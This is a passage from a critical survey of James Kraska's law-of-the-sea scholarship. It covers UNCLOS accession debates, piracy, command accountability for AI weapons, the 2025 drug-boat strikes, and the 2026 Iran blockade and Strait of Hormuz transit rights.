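Bernard Oxman, who had worked on the UNCLOS negotiations for the United States, made more technical criticisms in a law journal review, *The Free Sea* (Oxman 2020). He questioned the statement that President Wilson's speech of January 1917 mixed peacetime freedom of the seas with wartime neutral rights for the first time, noting that the Barbary Wars had already been about peacetime navigation. He also corrected a possible misreading of President Reagan's 1983 oceans policy. Reagan made American recognition of other countries' coastal rights depend on their respecting navigation,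 but he placed no conditions on foreigners' freedom to navigate off the American coast. The difference matters to the book's cause because a freedom that each state grants only in exchange for the same treatment is weaker than one that belongs to everybody.

The warmest praise for *The Free Sea* came from the *Naval War College Review*, which called it "a handbook for action", according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The institute published the book and the college employs both authors, so this praise carries less weight than Risk's or Oxman's more mixed assessments.

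### Whether the United States should join UNCLOS

Kraska has supported joining UNCLOS throughout his published work. In 2007 he called the treaty a national security success because it secured the navigation rights the maritime powers wanted. He rejected the objection that some members break the rules, calling it a novice's mistake to dismiss international law because states do not always obey it. As evidence that the treaty changes behavior, he cited Syria, which cut its territorial sea from 35 miles to 12 in 2003. His opponents could also use this example, because Syria, like the United States, is not a member, which shows that the rules can spread without membership.

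He and Brian Wilson, a frequent co-author, made the case again in *American Security and Law of the Sea* in 2009. The same year, in *Missing the Boat*, he argued that by staying out, the United States had left China, North Korea and Iran to promote their restrictive interpretations. According to Mahtab, *The Free Sea* also ends by urging the United States to join.

A debate that the Center for Maritime Strategy published in December 2023 is therefore rather surprising. Kraska and Pedrozo share the byline, but Kraska argued for joining and Pedrozo against. Either Pedrozo changed his mind after 2018, or he had accepted a conclusion in the joint book that he did not fully share.

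Pedrozo argued that the United States already has the treaty's navigation rights under customary law, so joining would only require it to contribute to the treaty's institutions and expose it to compulsory dispute settlement. He noted that nearly 30 percent of the members put conditions on the passage of foreign warships, and that China ignored the 2016 ruling against it in a case the Philippines brought. He called compulsory settlement both potentially disastrous and of minimal value. Both can be true if the United States would obey a ruling against it and China would not. He also argued that a strong Navy protects navigation better than the treaty does.

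Kraska agreed that most of the navigation rules are customary law, but said that membership would provide a compulsory way to enforce them. This argument is weakest in a case like the *Impeccable*, because Article 298 lets members exclude disputes about military activities from compulsory settlement, and China did so in 2006. His arguments about the seabed are stronger. Members can submit their continental shelf claims to an expert commission, which makes the limits harder to challenge. A mining company licensed through the International Seabed Authority has secure legal title to its site, while one acting under American law alone would face objections from both allies and rivals.

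Kraska held the same position in 2007 and 2023 but shifted his emphasis. The earlier article dealt mainly with naval mobility, while the later one gave much more space to minerals and the continental shelf. In the fall of 2026 he told the D.C. Bar that he believed the United States could legally mine the deep seabed as a non-member, but that most legal authorities disagreed and that staying out carried "huge political costs". He also pointed to Russia, which had spent 25 years collecting data to support its Arctic claims through the treaty's procedures.

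### Piracy, technology and reference works

*Contemporary Maritime Piracy* came out at the height of the attacks off Somalia. Kraska and Wilson had already published about ten articles on piracy in 2008 and 2009, one of them subtitled "The Coalition Is the Strategy". Any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas, so navies had the authority to capture Somali pirates, but often no country was willing to put them on trial. The book treats piracy as a problem for diplomats and courts as well as warships.

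*International Maritime Security Law* extends that approach to drug smuggling, terrorism, migration and weapons shipments. Kraska and Pedrozo present maritime security as its own field, drawing on treaties, shipping regulations and UN Security Council resolutions. The book is more a reference work than an argument, although it reflects their preference for cooperation among navies.

In 2011 Kraska also worked with Myron Nordquist and Satya Nandan on the seventh volume of *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea: A Commentary* and on a companion volume of documents. The commentary traces how negotiators arrived at the treaty's text, and lawyers use it to interpret disputed articles. Kraska joined the project late, decades after others had begun it.

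Two books from 2022 deal with new technology. *Emerging Technology and the Law of the Sea*, which he edited with Young Kil Park, collects essays on subjects such as autonomous ships, cybersecurity and offshore energy. *Disruptive Technology and the Law of Naval Warfare*, written with Pedrozo, examines how the rules of war at sea apply to unmanned vessels, seabed cables, satellites and civilian ships that support a navy. His CV omits the second book, though it includes blog posts.

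Kraska's 2024 CV lists one more collection, *Cultural Influences on the Law of the Sea*, as forthcoming that year. It also lists four books in progress: the second edition of the Newport Manual, a sequel to *Emerging Technology*, a casebook on oceans law with Charles Norchi, and another book with Pedrozo, *International Maritime Law in Peace and War*.

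## Articles and public arguments on AI weapons, drug boats and the Iran blockade

Kraska was writing about uncrewed machines long before his two technology books of 2022. A 1995 article dealt with expendable ocean instruments, which he had studied at Woods Hole. These are cheap probes that a ship or aircraft drops into the sea and does not recover. One common type measures the water temperature as it sinks and sends the readings up a thin wire. Navies want the readings because temperature affects sonar's range. The legal questions are whether leaving a probe on the seabed counts as dumping, and whether using one in a foreign exclusive economic zone counts as scientific research, which needs the coastal state's consent.

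He returned to the subject in a 1998 piece on uninhabited forces and a 2010 piece on unmanned naval systems. By then the United States was regularly killing people with missiles fired from drones. A machine that can attack raises a harder problem than a probe does, because someone may be held responsible for the people it kills by mistake.

### The commander and the AI weapon

In his 2021 article "Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict", Kraska responded to the claim that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. The article appeared in *International Law Studies*, which he helps edit. A court can try a soldier who murders a prisoner, but if software selects the wrong target, there may be nobody whose decision a court can punish. Human Rights Watch had made this objection in a 2015 report on "killer robots".

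Kraska argues that AI weapons create no accountability gap, because commanders answer personally for every weapon their forces have and every way they use it. This accountability comes with command and does not depend on who or what carried out a particular act, so letting an AI weapon select targets does not transfer any of it to the machine. The commander answers to senior officers and civilian leaders for choosing, using and overseeing the weapon. They can impose political, institutional and legal sanctions, including under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces.

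The Navy's treatment of ship captains shows how such a system works. In June 2017 the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. The captain was asleep in his cabin. The Navy relieved him of command without a criminal conviction. It later charged him with crimes but dropped the charges in 2019, and the Secretary of the Navy censured him instead.

Criminal command responsibility is much narrower than Kraska's concept, which also includes administrative and non-judicial measures, as Spadaro (2023) notes in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. To convict a commander over someone else's war crime, a court must find that the offender was the commander's subordinate and that the commander knew or had reason to know of the crime and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

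Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to find and destroy missile launchers along a road. The drone has done well in testing and on earlier missions. A family's van with pipes tied to its roof produces a combination of sensor readings that no tester anticipated, and the drone destroys it within seconds.

A court would struggle to convict the commander of a war crime. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, accepts that prosecutors could charge someone who intentionally programmed a weapon to commit a crime, or who recklessly deployed in a city a weapon that could not distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. Nobody did either here. Command responsibility does not help prosecutors, because in Spadaro's view a weapon cannot be a subordinate. Some scholars reply that commanders control an autonomous weapon much as they would troops, by limiting its area of operations or withdrawing it. Spadaro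 answers that this is true of every weapon. A machine also cannot form the state of mind that a war crime requires, so there is no underlying crime for the commander to have prevented.

Even if a court overlooked those difficulties, it would still have to decide what the commander should have known. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* bases liability on what was reasonably foreseeable, and acknowledges that this is unclear for AI weapons. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a system working at machine speed may give a commander no warning before the harm occurs. A commander can know in general what the weapon can do without having notice of a particular crime.

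Under Kraska's approach, the commander's superiors could still investigate the strike and relieve or reprimand the commander. But a court-martial for dereliction of duty requires at least negligence, and this commander was not negligent. In the hardest case, then, only administrative measures are left. The same chain of command that approved the weapon decides whether to use them, without any say from the family in the van.

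The two sides therefore mean different things by accountability. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, defines the gap as the difficulty of holding people criminally responsible for war crimes when they have little or no control over the weapon. Kraska shows that a commander can still lose his or her career over the van, but not that anyone could go to prison for it. His claim that there is no gap thus holds for military discipline but not for criminal law.

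Kevin Jon Heller, whom Bo was answering, offers a better defense against the criminal-law objection. He argues that a human pilot who honestly mistook the van for a launcher would not have committed a war crime either. Bo disputes the comparison, but it suggests that part of the gap existed before AI. Autonomy may change how often such cases occur and how hard they are to investigate. The Lieber Institute's March 2026 post *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* stresses how hard it is to prove intent or negligence when an AI weapon goes wrong.

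Others want to change the criminal law. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) would adapt command responsibility and the rules on accomplices to AI rather than impose strict liability, which is punishment without proof of fault. Strict liability would allow the commander in the van case to be convicted despite having done everything right.

Filler's position in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) is closer to Kraska's. Filler holds that commanders may not use a system whose effects they cannot reasonably foresee, so the blame for an unpredictable weapon falls on those who authorized it. Records of the system's decisions can then be used as evidence against them. This reasoning works well for a badly understood weapon, but much less well for a carefully tested one that fails once in ten thousand missions.

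Some governments have written a version of Kraska's rule into policy. Australia requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI and does not let that officer transfer accountability to the technology, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The accountable person is therefore identified before anything goes wrong, though a prosecutor would still have to prove that the officer was at fault.

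The family might do better with a claim against the state. International law attributes the acts of a country's armed forces to the country, whether a person or a machine carried them out. Crootof proposes building on this by making states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons, even when no individual is guilty. Kraska's theory is compatible with that proposal but does not provide for payment.

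### The drug boats

On September 2, 2025, American forces destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed all eleven people on board. President Trump said they belonged to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang the United States had designated a terrorist organization in February. By mid-December the military had carried out more than twenty such strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific.

Kraska defended the campaign in *The Case for U.S. Self-Defense against Narcoterrorism*, a co-written American Affairs essay dated December 15. It opens in almost the same words as *U.S. Exercises Self-Defense To Destroy Narco-Terrorist Boats*, a RealClearWire article of September 23, so the argument probably took shape within three weeks of the first strike. According to a note, the views are the authors' own and not Navy policy. Readers could not check how closely Kraska's argument matched the government's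 main legal justification, a Justice Department memo dated September 5, which was still secret when the Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group, compiled *Killing Spree*.

The essay begins by arguing that the cartels have changed from criminal businesses into terrorist groups, some better armed than governments, and that decades of trying to arrest smugglers at sea have mostly failed. It describes Tren de Aragua as a tool of Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela, citing the 2024 abduction and murder of a Venezuelan dissident in Chile, along with shootings of police officers and takeovers of apartment buildings in the United States.

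They concede that under American law, designating a group as terrorist does not authorize force against it, but argue that the president's constitutional power as commander in chief does. They cite earlier expeditions against armed groups, such as the landing at Amelia Island in 1817 and General Pershing's pursuit of Pancho Villa into Mexico in 1916–17.

The strikes are harder for them to justify under international law. The UN Charter permits self-defense against an "armed attack", and in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) the International Court of Justice held that only the more serious uses of force qualify. They think the court invented this threshold and left countries unable to respond to low-level attacks. They prefer the long-standing American view that any illegal use of force can trigger self-defense. Organizing irregular forces to attack another country is a use of force, and they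 consider Tren de Aragua such an irregular force, so they conclude that the United States may strike it.

Even someone who accepts the American view of self-defense can doubt that it applies here. The essay counts about 500,000 overdose deaths from 2020 to 2025, but attributes more than 70 percent of them to synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl from Mexico. Those deaths do little to justify striking a boat leaving Venezuela. The violence in American cities is closer to a use of force, but its link to Maduro is weak. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates American intelligence assessments, concluded in April 2025 that his government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States.

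Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, and Ken Watkin, a former judge advocate general of the Canadian Forces who also once held the Stockton chair, rejected the legal case for the strikes. They found no armed attack that would justify self-defense and no armed conflict that would let the military kill the gang's members on sight. Just Security's *Using Labels, Not Law, to Justify Lethal Force* (2025) also concluded that the first strike appeared unlawful.

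The right of self-defense determines whether a country may use force, but not whom it may kill. In an armed conflict, soldiers can attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate danger. Outside one, the rules are closer to those for police, who can kill only to stop an imminent threat to life. An armed conflict with a non-state group requires sustained fighting and a group that is organized and armed. The Trump administration told Congress it was in such a conflict with the cartels, but drug smuggling does not count as fighting.

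Kraska and his co-author spend little time on this. They observe that the boat was alone in international waters, so a strike had almost no chance of hitting civilians. But the absence of bystanders does not show that the eleven people on board were anything other than civilians suspected of a crime, whom the Coast Guard could have arrested.

The essay ends its legal argument by appealing to the equality of sovereign states, under which the American view of self-defense "must be respected as equally valid". Kraska could hardly accept the same reasoning from Iran, whose own view of the law the United States rejects.

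### Sanctions, capture and blockade in the war with Iran

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026. On March 4 a US submarine sank the Iranian frigate IRIS *Dena* in the Indian Ocean, about 19 nautical miles offshore and so outside any country's territorial sea. Four days later Kraska (2026) defended the sinking in *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law*. This was one of his easier cases, because once two countries are at war, each can legally attack the other's warships without warning anywhere outside neutral waters, even far from the main fighting.

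He then wrote the introduction and first four chapters of *The Second Tanker War*, a special issue of *International Law Studies*. The title refers to the attacks on tankers during the Iran–Iraq War. The chapters cover sanctions, the boarding of stateless ships, blockade and capture, and the Strait of Hormuz. His slides for a June 18 webinar at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, *Understanding the Strait of Hormuz and International Law* (2026), summarize his reasoning on most of these subjects.

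The United States has both peacetime and wartime grounds for stopping a tanker that carries Iranian oil. The main peacetime ground is statelessness, because the "shadow fleet" of tankers that evade sanctions often uses false or doubtful registrations. Under American law a ship counts as stateless if, for example, the country where it claims to be registered denies the claim, or if it flies two flags. Kraska also cites *Marino-Garcia*, in which an American appeals court held that the United States needs no other connection to a stateless ship to exercise jurisdiction over it. Many lawyers in other countries disagree. UNCLOS allows a warship to board such a ship and check its papers, but does not expressly allow anyone to keep the ship or its cargo.

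In war, states gain wider powers of search and capture, and their warships may attack merchant ships that refuse to comply. On April 13 the United States also declared a blockade of Iran's ports. Kraska called the blockade lawful because the law of armed conflict applies to any conflict between two states, declared or not. He made the argument that month in an NPR interview, which Connecticut Public carried as *International maritime law expert explains legality of U.S. blockade of Iranian ports* (2026). He considered economic pressure a legitimate aim and thought it had already had some success.

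That argument assumes that the rules for fighting a war apply no matter who was right to start it. Most lawyers accept this because soldiers on both sides need the same protections. Some critics still argue that the war itself is illegal. IBTimes UK's *Strait Of Hormuz* reports the argument that it is a crime of aggression because the Security Council had not authorized it and it was not self-defense. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes blockading another state's ports, so a valid claim of self-defense matters for the blockade as well as for the first airstrikes.

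Kraska's slides set out such a claim, based on attacks by Iran's proxies and on Iran's progress toward a nuclear weapon. They label it the "U.S. Position", so they are better evidence of how he understands Washington's case than of whether he finds it convincing. The slides also describe the strikes as confined to nuclear sites and Revolutionary Guard command posts. This could be true only of the opening attacks, since the United States had sunk more than thirty Iranian warships by March 8.

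Neutral shipping is a harder problem for Kraska. The law of blockade lets a warship use force against a neutral country's ship that tries to get through, while the UN Charter generally forbids force against countries that have attacked nobody. This conflict stayed largely theoretical for decades because navies rarely fought each other. An article on blockades at Just Security quotes the scholar Magne Frostad's warning that routine use of the naval rules could be "a grave violation of the UN Charter". Kraska reads the law as giving priority to the older naval rules, but governments have never clearly decided whether the Charter displaced them.

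The United States also maintained the blockade during a ceasefire. According to a separate Just Security analysis, the United States was claiming wartime powers over neutral ships while refraining from airstrikes, and Iran considered the blockade a blatant breach of the truce. Kraska told NPR that the blockade would continue until the conflict had a "concrete end". A ceasefire suspends fighting without ending a war, but whether a blockade can continue during one depends on what the parties agreed.

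Some captures took place far from Iran. EJIL: Talk!'s *Beyond the Blockaded Area* describes the seizure of the tanker *Tifani* in the Indian Ocean in April. The ship had loaded oil at Iran's main export terminal and left before the United States announced the blockade, so it could not have breached the blockade. Kraska can reply that, with or without a blockade, a navy may search a ship on the high seas and decide whether the ship or its cargo has "enemy character". But ships in the shadow fleet often sail under neutral flags, with their ownership hidden behind several companies. Widening the test for enemy character would reduce the protection that a neutral flag provides.

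### Transit through Hormuz

Kraska had been writing about Hormuz for more than a decade before the war. His 2014 article "Legal Vortex in the Strait of Hormuz" dealt with the problem that neither Iran nor the United States has joined UNCLOS, the treaty that created transit passage. Iran maintains that only members can claim that right. It holds that foreign ships have only innocent passage, that warships need permission in advance, and that Iran can regulate or suspend the traffic.

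Kraska mainly answers by pointing to the bargain behind the treaty, in which states accepted transit passage in exchange for a wider territorial sea. Hormuz is about 21 nautical miles across at its narrowest, and it has no high-seas corridor there only because Iran and Oman each claim 12 miles. He argues that Iran therefore cannot claim 12 miles and refuse transit passage. Chatham House's *The Strait of Hormuz, shipping, and law* (2026) makes the same argument.

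In his slides, he adds that Iran and Oman jointly proposed the strait's shipping lanes in 1968, and that the strait stayed open through the Iran–Iraq War and the Gulf War of 1990–91. He also notes that Iran signed UNCLOS in 1982. A country that signs a treaty must not defeat its purpose while deciding whether to ratify it. Iran let American ships through for decades, as the Atlantic Council notes. But it objected to the American legal claim throughout, so its conduct could have been tolerance rather than agreement.

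The objection matters because a country that consistently opposes a customary rule while it is forming may not be bound by it. Fortune (2026) names Kraska among the leading scholars who support the American position, but describes the United States as an outlier. Only a few other countries, including Britain, France and Australia, argue that custom requires transit passage. A colleague of Kraska's, writing on Just Security, still thinks the better reading is that transit passage is a customary right.

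Kraska also relies on the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, which concerned Albania's responsibility for mines that had damaged British warships. The International Court of Justice held that warships can pass through international straits in peacetime without permission if their passage is innocent. The ruling supports Kraska's argument less than he suggests, because transit passage is a wider right than innocent passage. It weakens Iran's case more, because even if only innocent passage applies in Hormuz, the ruling gives Iran no right to require permission or close the strait in peacetime.

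The tolls are also hard to defend under either rule. Brookings' *Chokepoints and coercion* reports that Iran created a Persian Gulf Strait Authority, which must approve each voyage and proposes to charge up to $2 million. Innocent passage allows charges for particular services, such as pilotage, but not for passage alone.

In wartime, Iran does not have to let enemy warships sail past its coast unopposed. Kraska told NPR that neutral countries still keep their right of transit, and that Iran was unlawfully pushing traffic out of the established lanes toward Larak Island. When the interviewer asked whether the situation might encourage other countries to blockade important waterways, he discussed Iran's conduct but not the American blockade. The two differ legally because a blockade closes an enemy's ports, while closing Hormuz also cuts off Kuwait, Qatar and other countries that depend on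 the strait. A blockade can also stop neutral tankers, however, and their owners may see less of a difference.

In the June webinar Kraska also outlined an agreement under which Iran would use its best efforts to provide safe transit without tolls for 60 days and the United States would end its blockade within 30. He suggested a "Hormuz Declaration" modeled on the 1989 Jackson Hole agreement with the Soviet Union, the same precedent that he and Pedrozo had recommended for the seas around China. Unlike the Soviet Union, Iran gains leverage by restricting passage. Just Security's *Iran's Conditions for Reopening Hormuz* (2026) examines five conditions that an Iranian official set on August 8 for reopening the strait, including an end to the blockade, the withdrawal of American forces from around Iran, and full compensation for war damage.
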